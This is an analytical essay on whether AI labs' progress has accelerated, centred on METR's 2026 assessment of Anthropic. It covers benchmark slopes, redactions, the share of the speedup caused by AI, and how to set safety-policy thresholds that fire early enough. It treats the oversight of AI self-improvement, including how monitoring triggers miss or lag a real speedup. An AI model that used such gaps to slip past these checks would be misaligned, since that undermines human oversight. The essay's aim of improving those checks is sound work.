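Capability rises by *b* points a year before the date *t*₀ and by *b* + *c* points a year after it, so progress acceleration is (*b* + *c*)/*b*. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) examines METR's graph of Anthropic's models, on which the recent trend is about 29 points a year. METR put that at 1.9 times the earlier rate, so the earlier rate must have been about 15 points a year.

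The speedup depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. According to Brinsa, METR noted that a relatively slow stretch for Anthropic before late 2025 could make the later increase look larger than it is. If the company's normal pace was 20 points a year, its recent progress would be a speedup of only 1.45x.

A bend can also appear by chance when there are few models, so an analyst should check that two lines fit much better than one. Epoch AI has done this for the whole industry. It compared a single straight line with alternatives such as a line that may bend once, separate trends for reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before they answer) and other models, and smooth curves such as a quadratic and an exponential. It decided whether the line should bend using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes every extra parameter. Epoch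 dated the industry's acceleration to 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared.

A one-time jump is hard to distinguish from a lasting change of slope. In the system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the scores of its best models up to Opus 4.6, which rose by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line. If Anthropic's pace had doubled in October 2025, a model finished five months later would have been 5.7 points above it. But a one-time jump, perhaps from training a much larger model, could also explain the gap. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the line, which makes a one-time jump seem more likely, since a general speedup should have raised that model's score as well.

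Later models' scores can settle the question. In October 2026, the best model would still be about six points above the old line if there was a one-time jump, and almost 14 points above it if there was a doubling.

### What unreleased models add

AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index, includes models the company has not released. METR's assessment dated each model by the day most employees could use it, which puts released and unreleased models on the same timeline. An outsider who dates models by their launch sees improvements later and misses some of them.

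Including unreleased models changed the assessment of AI progress in 2026. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could validly be read as showing that progress jumped at Mythos and then continued at its old rate, but he thinks the internal models rule that out. Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5 had put the recent slope at about 1.7 times the earlier one. METR's figure is higher mainly because it includes newer unreleased models, according to Globaia.

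Two of the internal models add little information, because they share dates with public models and dprkay takes them to be other versions of the same underlying models. The scores in each pair are less than two points apart, or about three weeks of progress at the new rate. After having Claude redraw METR's graph in several ways, dprkay agreed that a jump alone doesn't fit the data. But a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. This is a good reason to think that part of the 1.9x came from one unusually large step, which may not happen again soon.

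### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On November 5, 2026, METR published the most thorough outside measurement of progress acceleration at any lab. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR conducted about fifteen interviews with employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It also saw metrics on several stages of training and forecasts for a future model. METR neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

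METR took no payment from Anthropic but used free tokens, mostly to analyze the data. Donations fund the organization, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

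Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. They would not have been surprised by 1.3x or 3x. The main published evidence was the AECI slope, which depends on how it is estimated.

| Analysis | Recent slope relative to the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5x |
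| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | about 1.7x |
| METR, main analysis | 1.9x (95% interval 1.5x to 2.8x) |
| METR, alternative analyses | 1.1x to 2.9x |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4x |
| dprkay, allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.63x |

The interval in METR's main analysis accounts only for uncertainty in each model's score, not for the choice of models or the assumption about how difficult the tasks within each benchmark are. Changing that assumption gives estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so more precise scores for the same models would not narrow the range much. Harder benchmarks would help, because Anthropic's current ones are, as METR acknowledges, increasingly saturated.

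METR offers two explanations for the fall to 1.4x when all developers' models are included, but does not settle on either. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, which would make the company's later gains look too large. The other is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. That would presumably distort the comparison with other developers and be a reason to prefer the figure based on Anthropic's models alone.

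A doubling is a reasonable best guess, but the published slopes alone suggest a slightly smaller speedup. The four single-figure estimates in the table run from 1.4x to 1.9x, and nobody outside Anthropic and METR can see how strongly the other evidence supports a doubling. It is much easier to believe that there was some speedup, since even the lowest of METR's alternative estimates is above 1x.

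### Epoch's index and the rest of the industry

Epoch's public index showed no comparable speedup for the industry through the summer of 2026. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the frontier, meaning the best score at each date, did start rising about twice as fast in 2024 but has risen at a roughly constant rate since.

METR may still be right about Anthropic. OpenAI accounted for most of the 2024 speedup, which put it in the lead. Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025, which nostalgebraist says is visible in Epoch's public scores without any internal data. While Anthropic was still catching up, its faster progress did little to raise the industry's best score. A trigger based on the industry-wide frontier could therefore miss a doubling at any lab that isn't in the lead.

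The two indices also weight skills differently. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested in the spring that Anthropic's index contains more coding by agents and Epoch's more mathematics. If so, Anthropic's index would rise faster in a year when the company concentrated on coding agents. Its researchers use AI more for coding than for anything else, so the emphasis suits a lab that wants to know how useful its models are for research, but it makes the index less suitable for claims about general capability.

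Epoch's latest reading is closer to METR's. Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9, scored 174, five points above the previous record and above the pre-Astra trend for reasoning models. Bogaart and colleagues caution that this is just one data point. They are right, since Mythos Preview was also far above its trend and could have been a one-time jump. If the next two or three leading models are further above the pre-Astra trend, the industry's pace will have risen a second time.

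All of these measures use tasks whose answers a computer or marking scheme can check. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, says it is unclear how well METR's findings apply to more complex work, and Epoch AI warns that progress on hard-to-verify tasks may not have sped up. This could happen because labs can train models by trial and error on tasks that a program can grade, so AI research may have become much faster at improving the skills that benchmarks measure. Models' skill at the messier parts of research, such as deciding which result to trust, could be improving at close to the old rate.

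Revenue offers a rough check, because customers also pay for help with messy tasks. Todd calculated that the combined revenue of frontier companies other than Google grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. Growth sped up mainly because Anthropic, which had been growing about 10x a year, had become a larger part of the total, while OpenAI had been growing at a fairly steady 3x to 4x. Revenue also depends on prices and marketing, so it can't disprove a speedup in capability, but the spring figures give no sign that Anthropic's models had started to become useful to customers faster than before.

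The benchmarks may not remain informative for long. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study of public models that METR did after its assessment, finds that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A lab that relies on capability trends will have to keep producing harder tests and run them on its old models as well as its new ones. Otherwise it can't tell whether a change in the trend comes from the models or from the tests.

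### How much of the speedup AI caused

A steeper slope could come from more computing power, more people, a new training method or help from AI. METR, which had Anthropic's own figures, is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The arithmetic also makes this explanation unlikely. The lab in the earlier example normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year. To double its pace through computing power alone, it would have to increase that power 27-fold each year instead of threefold. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in Anthropic's compute spending at 4x a year. That spending covers much more than training, but 4x growth is ordinary for a frontier lab and far below 27x.

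Ruling out training compute doesn't rule out experiment compute, which is the cause that Tadepalli emphasizes. METR's published conclusion leaves this possibility open.

Hiring is another possible explanation, and one Anthropic researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. It can't easily explain a doubling of overall progress, which takes a ninefold labor uplift in the equal-weights formula. Nine times as many people would provide less than that because they get in each other's way. But if the true acceleration is only 1.3x, the required uplift is about 2.6x, and unusually fast hiring could account for a good part of it, leaving less to attribute to AI.

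METR roughly guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI's help alone would have made it about 1.8 times as fast. At the ends of METR's range, that figure would be 1.24 or 2.6. METR calls the 80% substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share. Most of AI's contribution comes from helping people. METR found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life".

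METR also thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. nostalgebraist offers a plausible one, which is that Anthropic's speedup may have come from a change in training method that OpenAI had already made. OpenAI roughly doubled its pace in 2024, when it began training reasoning models with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens those that succeed. Anthropic's speedup was about the same size and came about a year later. Nobody credits coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents in 2024 were not good enough.

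This explanation fits the start of Anthropic's acceleration well and is compatible with METR's view of late 2025, but the two accounts differ on why the pace is still high a year later. METR thinks AI has since become the main cause, but a steady slope doesn't show this. OpenAI's pace also stayed high after 2024, before agents could have been responsible for much of it. Better evidence would be a second speedup at a lab that had already adopted reasoning models, or a sudden slowdown at a lab that lost access to its best agents. Fable 5.2's score may be the start of such a speedup.

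### The evidence behind the redactions

METR's report lacks most of the evidence for its attribution because of Anthropic's redactions. METR listed evidence it saw but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts. Cotra points out that METR's reasons for thinking AI is the main cause are also redacted.

The missing estimates of algorithmic progress would help most. AECI combines the effects of better algorithms and more training compute, so an outsider has to guess how much each contributed. Anthropic's own estimates would show whether and when its algorithms started improving faster. An outsider could then compare those dates with the arrival of new agents, training methods and chips.

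Publishing everything would not have settled the argument, though. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to put it together. Globaia's summary adds that METR changed its mind several times about bottlenecks that might arise in the next 12 months, and thinks it may have missed some.

Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made them harder to check. METR recorded Anthropic's reason for the redactions without endorsing it, and said that readers have to rely on METR's judgment much more than would be ideal. METR also disclosed that it could lose access by criticizing a company's redactions, which is a reason to take its complaint seriously.

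A more important gap for a speedup trigger is that the most detailed outside study of a lab's speedup contains no verified figure for the resources the trigger is supposed to move. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway, before METR had reached any conclusion.

### Why the slope changes late

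Capability trends lag behind research because someone has to find a better training method, test it on small models and combine it with other improvements before the lab trains a new model and measures what it can do. dprkay expects a fairly long delay between when a lab releases a model internally and when that model's help affects later scores. If so, the slope that METR measured in October mostly reflects help from models that staff had been using since the spring or earlier. It provides little evidence about the effect of the newer model that staff told METR made them 12 times as fast.

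Suppose a lab's capability scores normally rise 15 points a year, and its research doubles in speed on January 1. If it takes four months for the first extra improvements to reach a finished model, the scores stay on the old trend line until May, then pull above it by 1.25 points a month. Mythos Preview was almost six points above its trend line, which a one-time jump could explain, so a cautious lab might wait for a gap of at least five points. The gap takes another four months to get that large. By September, the lab has done sixteen months of research at the old pace, and its safety team has had only eight months to prepare.

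Dating models by when employees can first use them reduces this delay, since the lab doesn't have to wait for a public release. The lab could get even earlier evidence by checking whether new training methods are improving small test models faster than before, or by looking at its forecasts for a model it hasn't finished training. Anthropic had both kinds of evidence, and METR was able to see it. This evidence is less certain, because a method that works on a small model may do less for a large one. For each new model, the lab could record its forecast before training and compare it with the finished model's score. After a few models, it would know how far to trust the forecasts and could act on them months before the slope changed.

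## Setting the threshold early enough to act

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all written levels for AI research automation into their safety policies. A lab that wants extra safety staff at work by the time progress has doubled must allow for the months it needs to measure the speedup and move people, so it can't just copy one of these levels.

### The levels in the labs' policies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives two ways to reach its automated R&D threshold. Either the company's models become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost (within a factor of five), or progress accelerates dramatically, which is the doubling threshold.

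To meet the doubling threshold, Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of improvement in overall capabilities, so a forecast is enough. Cotra notes that in early November, Anthropic wrote in its stock market listing filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. But the threshold doesn't specify a date or probability. Under a literal reading, a company that expects its pace to double in 2029 has already met it, and a company that sees a 40% chance of a doubling next month can say that it doesn't expect one. A speedup trigger should specify a date and a probability, for example a 30% chance of a doubling within ten months.

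The rate also has to be double two baselines. One is the rate Anthropic would expect if AI weren't contributing significantly to research. METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the company's acceleration. If progress has doubled, it would have reached 1.2 times the old rate without AI, so the current pace is only about 1.7 times this baseline. On this strict reading, Anthropic would need to reach 2.4 times its old rate. Cotra reads the policy less strictly and concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

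The second baseline is Anthropic's fastest rate of progress over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Using the fastest rate avoids mistaking a normal pace for a doubling just because it is compared with a slow stretch. If that baseline were 20 points a year on AECI, for example, a doubling would require 40, well above Anthropic's recent rate of 29.

It must also be plausible that automation of research or engineering is a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or chips. "Plausible" is a low bar, which helps the threshold be met early. But the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, so a company could accept that AI had doubled its pace and still argue that the threshold hasn't been met because a shortage of experiment compute will prevent further acceleration. A lab that only wants to know when to move labor to safety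 should drop this last condition, since its safety team would need the people just as much if the pace stayed doubled.

Anthropic has revised the wording several times. In March 2025 it split an earlier threshold into two levels, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatic acceleration, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). By February 2026 the test was whether AI could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) that it meant overall progress. That version still had only the first baseline and required only that the trend "could lead" to greater acceleration. By July Anthropic had added the second baseline and changed "could" to "seems likely to", both of which make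 the threshold harder to meet.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels for AI self-improvement, High and Critical. OpenAI requires safeguards before it deploys a model at the High level and while it is still developing one at the Critical level. The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also has two levels, one for faster progress and one for replacing researchers.

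| Level | Pace of progress | Ability of the models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, automated R&D (either is enough) | 2x both baselines | could replace all its research scientists and engineers |
| OpenAI, High | none given | as useful as giving each researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| OpenAI, Critical (either is enough) | 5x the 2024 pace, for several months | a superhuman research scientist |
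| Google DeepMind (two separate levels) | substantially faster than in 2020–2024, such as 2x | could replace any team at Google that works on improving AI |

OpenAI's threshold, a fivefold pace of progress sustained for "several months", is much too late for a speedup trigger. The essay *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* calculates that about three years of progress could accumulate before the trigger fires. That is right if "several months" means about seven, since seven months at five times the old pace bring 35 months of progress. OpenAI doesn't specify the number, and three months would bring 15. The threshold may have changed since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework.

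### Working back from a doubling

Suppose a lab wants its extra safety staff in place when progress acceleration reaches 2x. As an illustration, not a forecast, let the acceleration be 1.3x today and 2x in a year, growing by the same percentage every month. If the lab needs *L* months to measure the speedup and reassign people, the trigger has to fire when the acceleration reaches

$$P_{\text{fire}} = 1.3 \times \left(\frac{2}{1.3}\right)^{(12 - L)/12}$$

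With *L* = 10, the exponent is 2/12 and the threshold is about 1.4x. The trigger has to fire two months from now, when the acceleration has barely increased.

A lab could easily take ten months to respond. It could spend four of them waiting for enough new models to show a change in the trend. An outside assessment would take about three more, judging by METR's, which ran from mid-August to early November. Choosing the safety projects, moving people and letting them learn the work would take the last three. If the lab could do all this in six months, it could wait until the speedup reached 1.6x, and if it needed only three, until 1.8x.

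If the lab instead waits until it measures a 2x speedup and the growth continues, the added safety staff arrive when progress is running at almost 2.9x, close to the tripling that Davidson regards as dangerous. In the ten months before they arrive, the lab makes as much progress as it used to make in two years, with a safety team sized for a slower lab.

If growth is slower than in this example, a higher threshold would still leave enough time to act. But the lab won't know the growth rate in advance, so it should set the threshold using the fastest growth it considers reasonably likely.

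### An early signal or a sure one

A lab can hardly tell a 1.4x acceleration from noise. METR's interval for Anthropic's AECI slope, 1.5x to 2.8x, allows for an error of a factor of about 1.37 in either direction. With errors of that size, a true 1.4x could give a reading from about 1.0x (no acceleration) to 1.9x.

The table shows how often a single reading would set off a trigger, if errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

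| Trigger fires at a reading of | True pace 1.0x | True pace 1.4x | True pace 2x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 27% | 94% | over 99% |
| 1.4x | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| 1.8x | under 1% | 6% | 75% |
| 2.0x | under 1% | 1% | 50% |

A lab that sets its trigger at a reading of 2x will miss a true doubling half the time. A trigger at 1.1x would catch almost every true 1.4x speedup, but more than a quarter of readings would set it off even if nothing had changed. Of the four levels, 1.4x looks like the best because it rarely gives a false alarm, though it would still miss a true 1.4x speedup half the time. In the lead-time example, a second reading three months later would raise the chance of catching the speedup to 75%, but a lab that catches it only then is three months behind schedule.

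These odds are optimistic, because METR's interval leaves out errors from the choice of analysis. Averaging repeated readings won't remove those errors if they all use the same benchmarks and method.

### Firing before anyone is sure

One way to act earlier is to set the threshold at the point where the lab can no longer rule out a capability, without waiting for proof of it. OpenAI did this for hacking ability in August 2026, when it tested Astra and published its conclusion that it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber capability. By September 1 it had run more evaluations and decided that the model did meet that level, as OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains. Acting on the first result gained the company some weeks.

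For speedup, the equivalent rule would fire when a lab can no longer rule out a doubling. With METR's margin of error, the interval includes 2x once the measured speedup reaches about 1.5x, close to the level in the lead-time example. If the margin were only 1.2x in either direction, the trigger wouldn't fire until 1.7x. A lab that wants to avoid moving people too soon therefore has a reason to measure more precisely. It also has a reason to leave awkward sources of error out of the interval, so it should decide in advance which ones to include.

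Anthropic has also acted without being sure that a model had reached a threshold, though its response was less demanding. It was finding it harder to rule out that its models had reached the old entry-level threshold, and the assessments were more subjective than it liked. So when it launched Opus 4.5, it committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, whether or not that model met the threshold. It wrote one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it judged that the model did not meet the threshold.

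### How well people have forecast the speedup

A lab can also start its response based on a forecast that the pace of research will double by the time the response is ready. This would give the lab the most time, but forecasts so far have not been good enough to trust on their own.

Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026. Greenblatt's April guess of a 1.55x labor uplift fits that range, since it implies about 1.2x overall with his own weights. METR's best estimate in October was about 2x, and its range started at 1.3x, the top of Greenblatt's. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. A lab that had relied on any of these people's forecasts in January would probably not have moved anyone to safety work.

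The comparison is somewhat unfair to Greenblatt because METR measured the total speedup, including any part AI didn't cause. If the true speedup is 1.3x and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's part is 1.24x, well inside his range. His forecast also looks better if Anthropic's trend bent because the company adopted reasoning training late, as nostalgebraist suspects. It looks bad only if METR's central estimates are roughly right, which seems more likely than not.

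Other people have also underestimated AI capabilities. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, revisited her January forecast of time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes about half the time. In January, the longest time horizon for software tasks was about five hours, and her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and she already felt that her forecast was much too conservative. After METR's report, Davidson (2026) wrote in *Updates from METR report* that AI was much better at AI research than he had realized, and improving faster.

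People have also overestimated AI progress. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of runaway AI progress, models can soon do research tasks that would take people months. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the scenario's task lengths with data from inside OpenAI and Google on the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and found the scenario's figures more than 100 times too high. Yet Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's overall speedup is several months ahead of the same scenario. Both can be right, because models that fail at long, messy projects can still save researchers a great deal of time on short ones. A lab therefore shouldn't infer speedup from a forecast of task length.

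Recent forecasts of acceleration were mostly too low, so a forecast-based trigger should fire before the median forecast reaches 2x. Setting the threshold at a 25% or 30% chance of a doubling would leave room for forecasters to underestimate again. The lab should also ask forecasters for probabilities rather than a single estimate of the speedup, so that it can later check whether outcomes they gave a 30% chance happened about 30% of the time.

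### Triggering on labor uplift first

Labor uplift changes before capability does, and it changes by more than overall progress. In the equal-weights formula, labor uplift is already about 3.2x when overall progress is at 1.4x.

A trigger based on uplift can therefore tolerate more error. If a survey shows 3.2x and could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 either way, the true uplift is between 2.1x and 4.8x, which means overall progress of 1.2x to 1.6x. That is a narrower range than the benchmark trend gives at the same point. Converting uplift to overall progress also adds some error, since a 3.2x uplift already means 1.6x progress with Greenblatt's weights.

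At Anthropic, a trigger set at a raw survey answer of 3.2x would have fired in March 2026, when staff reported 4x for Mythos Preview, about seven months before METR finished its assessment. Dividing the 4x by 1.5 to correct for the perception gap gives 2.7x, which is below the trigger. Kwa's central estimate from code output, published in July, was about 2.5x, also too low. A lab therefore has to decide beforehand whether its threshold applies to raw or corrected answers. Raw answers are better for an early warning because the survey's upward bias partly makes up for the months the response will take.

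In its May review of Anthropic's risk report, METR recommended that the company report more evidence of this leading kind.

### A cheap first level

Anthropic suggests in the July version of its policy that it may make sense to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding responses. This seems like the best remedy because it lets a lab act on an uncertain signal without losing much if the signal is wrong.

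At the first level, perhaps a reported labor uplift of 3x, the lab would only prepare. It would list the people and computing power to move, agree on the safety projects and book an outside assessment. Preparing early also shortens the remaining delay. If it cuts the ten months to five, the second level in the lead-time example can rise from 1.4x to almost 1.7x. A reading would almost never reach that level if nothing had changed.

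Using several instruments helps in a similar way, but the lab must decide how to combine them. Take two independent measures that each have a 50% chance of detecting a true 1.4x speedup and a 2% chance of firing when nothing has changed. If either can set off the trigger, the lab detects the speedup 75% of the time and gets a false alarm about 4% of the time. If both must fire, it detects the speedup only 25% of the time, with almost no false alarms. The natural choice is to start preparations when either measure fires and move people only when both do.

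That arithmetic assumes that the two measures' errors are unrelated. Surveys and code counts don't meet that assumption, because both overstate the speedup when people use AI to do quick, low-value work they would otherwise have skipped. Better pairs would be a survey with a benchmark trend, or timed tasks with a count of the improvements that reach the main training run.

### When research tests stop ruling things out

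Tests of what models can do in AI research could give the earliest warning, since a lab can run them before its staff have used a new model. But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the report of that name, notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score near the top. Anthropic still rated this risk "low", but with noticeably less conviction.

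As a test saturates, the upper end of the estimate becomes uncertain before the lower end does. Opus 4.6 failed so few of METR's tasks that the confidence interval around its 12-hour time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. A trigger that fires only when a 24-hour horizon is proven would not have fired, but one that fires unless the lab can rule out a 24-hour horizon would have. Once the tests are fully saturated, neither trigger is useful, because the first can never fire and the second always does.

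The essay on OpenAI's red line proposes halting development when METR's time horizon passes two months. An independent body would do the measuring, a clear improvement on a company checking itself. But two months is about 340 working hours, far beyond what METR's tests could measure at the start of the year. The tests might also be a poor measure of performance on real work. Naam found that time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores, at 80% success, were 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally. If the same ratio applied here, a two-month horizon on the tests would correspond to about ten hours on real research.

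In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues partly restored the tests' ability to measure the most capable models by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks, but they still found research-related capabilities harder to measure than before. In one task, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new evaluations of AI systems for METR's researchers to score, and the researchers found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

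The lab should watch in particular the tasks that models still fail, because the human judgment they require may be limiting the rest of the research. If models began to design evaluations that experts wanted to use, the lab should expect its speedup to rise soon, even if every other measure looked normal. This test is slow because people have to judge each answer, and the judges may disagree.

### What each mistake costs

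How early to fire also depends on how much a false alarm costs compared with a miss. If a false alarm costs *F* and a miss costs *M*, the lab should act once the probability of a real speedup exceeds

$$p = \frac{F}{F + M}$$

If a miss is nine times as costly, that means acting at a 10% chance.

For a trigger that only moves labor, *F* is modest. Suppose the lab from earlier, with 1,000 researchers each five times as productive with AI, moves 200 of them to safety for six months. Its capabilities teams lose 22% of their labor, but computing power still contributes as much as before, so with equal weights overall progress falls by only about 8%. Over six months the lab loses about two weeks of progress and gains 100 researcher-years of safety work, some of which will be useful anyway.

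The harm from a miss is harder to estimate. In the lead-time example, a miss leaves the safety team short-handed during two years' worth of progress. Often that would do little harm, as with Anthropic's July models, which METR judged to pose little catastrophic risk. But each later model is more capable, and a lab can't know beforehand which one will have the serious problem. Waiting for even odds would be justified only if a miss did no more harm than a false alarm, which loses about two weeks of progress, and that is very hard to believe.

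False alarms have downsides that this calculation leaves out. Some of the people who move will be worse at safety research than at their old jobs, at least for a while. Two weeks can matter to a company racing a rival to release a model. After several false alarms, managers will start looking for reasons to ignore the trigger. With a 2% chance of a false alarm per reading and four readings a year, a lab would get one about every 12 years, so repeated false alarms are mainly a problem for triggers set very low.

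More burdensome responses need stronger evidence. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring has a compute overhead of about 20%, and pausing development would be a far greater burden. A lab could sensibly prepare at a 10% chance of a doubling, move researchers at 30%, and require better than even odds before it stops training.

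## Getting an honest reading: Anthropic's doubling threshold in 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its doubling threshold. In April it had estimated that AI's effect on its overall pace was well short of a doubling, and in August it had reported publicly that the speedup was less than 2x. The private version of the August report was much less definite. Each public statement was defensible when Anthropic made it, but anyone relying on them would have thought the company was further from a doubling than its own staff did.

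### From April to the August risk report

Anthropic's scores were already rising faster than their old trend when it introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April. In a passage of the system card that andsoitis posted on Hacker News, the company attributed this to specific advances that human researchers had made without meaningful help from the models of the time. It promised to keep watching in case AI became the cause. METR later reached a similar view of late 2025, so the explanation has held up fairly well. But it covers only how the acceleration began, and by summer the question was whether AI was keeping it going.

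On July 8 Anthropic revised the threshold's wording. According to its change log, people had pointed out that progress could be steady or slowing but still much faster than it would be without AI. Suppose the easy ideas run out, and a lab that would slow to half its old pace without AI keeps its old pace with it. AI has then doubled what the lab's progress would otherwise be, but capabilities arrive no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this should not count, because it wants the threshold to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement.

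That is a sensible reason, but the timing was unfortunate because the August report assessed the company as of July 15, one week after the change. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects labs to modify a threshold, or otherwise ignore it, whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Nothing public suggests that Anthropic did this in July, but a lab that rewrites a rule a week before applying it will find that suspicion hard to rebut.

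Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also covered unreleased models, including one called "Model 2". Its AECI score was 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress, according to Mowshowitz. But on a test of how well models could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, against 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for the newer Mythos 5. A trigger based on AECI alone would hardly have registered this model. Mowshowitz guesses that Anthropic built it for internal work without giving it many general skills. As Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported, the company had no plans to release the model, so outsiders couldn't test it.

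### "Less than a factor of 2"

In the public version, Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speedup in 2025, but thought its models had since been a key reason the faster trend continued.

METR also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97x. It thought the public version understated the acceleration, and that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

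METR was right about this, because nobody can measure a lab's pace to within 2%. If the error is as large as in METR's estimate of the AECI slope (a factor of about 1.37 either way), a reading of 1.97x means a true pace between 1.4x and 2.7x, with about a 46% chance of being above 2x. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which would lower that chance somewhat. But "less than a factor of 2" suggests that the company had ruled out a doubling, which its own figures made nearly as likely as not.

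In its review of the report, published on November 5, METR found it plausible that the July 15 models had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned toward thinking they had not. These views are compatible, since someone who puts the chance of a crossing at 35% would call it plausible but still think it probably hadn't happened.

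The disagreement therefore matters less than it seems. On METR's evidence, a trigger that fires when a doubling is more likely than not would probably not have fired in July, but one that fires at a 30% chance, as suggested earlier for moving researchers, might well have. Anthropic's published sentence didn't contain enough information to apply either rule.

### Six weeks of filings and system cards

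Anthropic published two more estimates in the autumn. In late September, the Opus 5.5 system card put the speedup at 1.5x or more, and the Haiku 5.5 card raised the figure to about 1.7x. Neither card showed conclusively whether the company was close to its threshold.

Anthropic made its next disclosures in the documents it filed to sell shares to the public. In the original filing of October 26, it warned investors that it might not recognize a significant acceleration until after it had happened. In an amendment on November 2, it admitted that this had already happened once and said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It didn't say which acceleration it had recognized late. The most likely candidate is the one that began in late 2025, which Anthropic was still trying to explain in April.

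METR's two documents followed on November 5. A day later, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already met the threshold. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. On November 9, Anthropic wrote in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It filed its second amendment the next day, having now determined that the company met the threshold. It based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

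| Date in 2026 | Where the reading appeared | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview card | well short of 2x |
| August | risk report, public version | less than 2x |
| August | risk report, private version | just below 2x, with more than 2x plausible |
| late September | Opus 5.5 card | at least 1.5x |
| by early November | Haiku 5.5 card | about 1.7x |
| November 5 | METR's assessment | about 2x |
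| November 9 | Mythos 5.2 card | threshold not met by this model |
| November 10 | share-offering filing | threshold met by the company |

The published estimates of the speedup rose from 1.5x to 2x in about six weeks, but most of that rise may not be real. The August estimate drew on leading indicators, whereas the 1.7x in the Haiku card comes from the slope of AECI, which lags. Anthropic's private estimate was already close to 2x in the summer, so at least some of the apparent rise came from changing the measure.

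The statements of November 9 and 10 are compatible, since one is about a single model and the other is about the company's trend. Anthropic's policy also lets it count a doubling that it only expects. But the company didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Outsiders could argue about the 1.97x figure, but they have no figure for the November determination.

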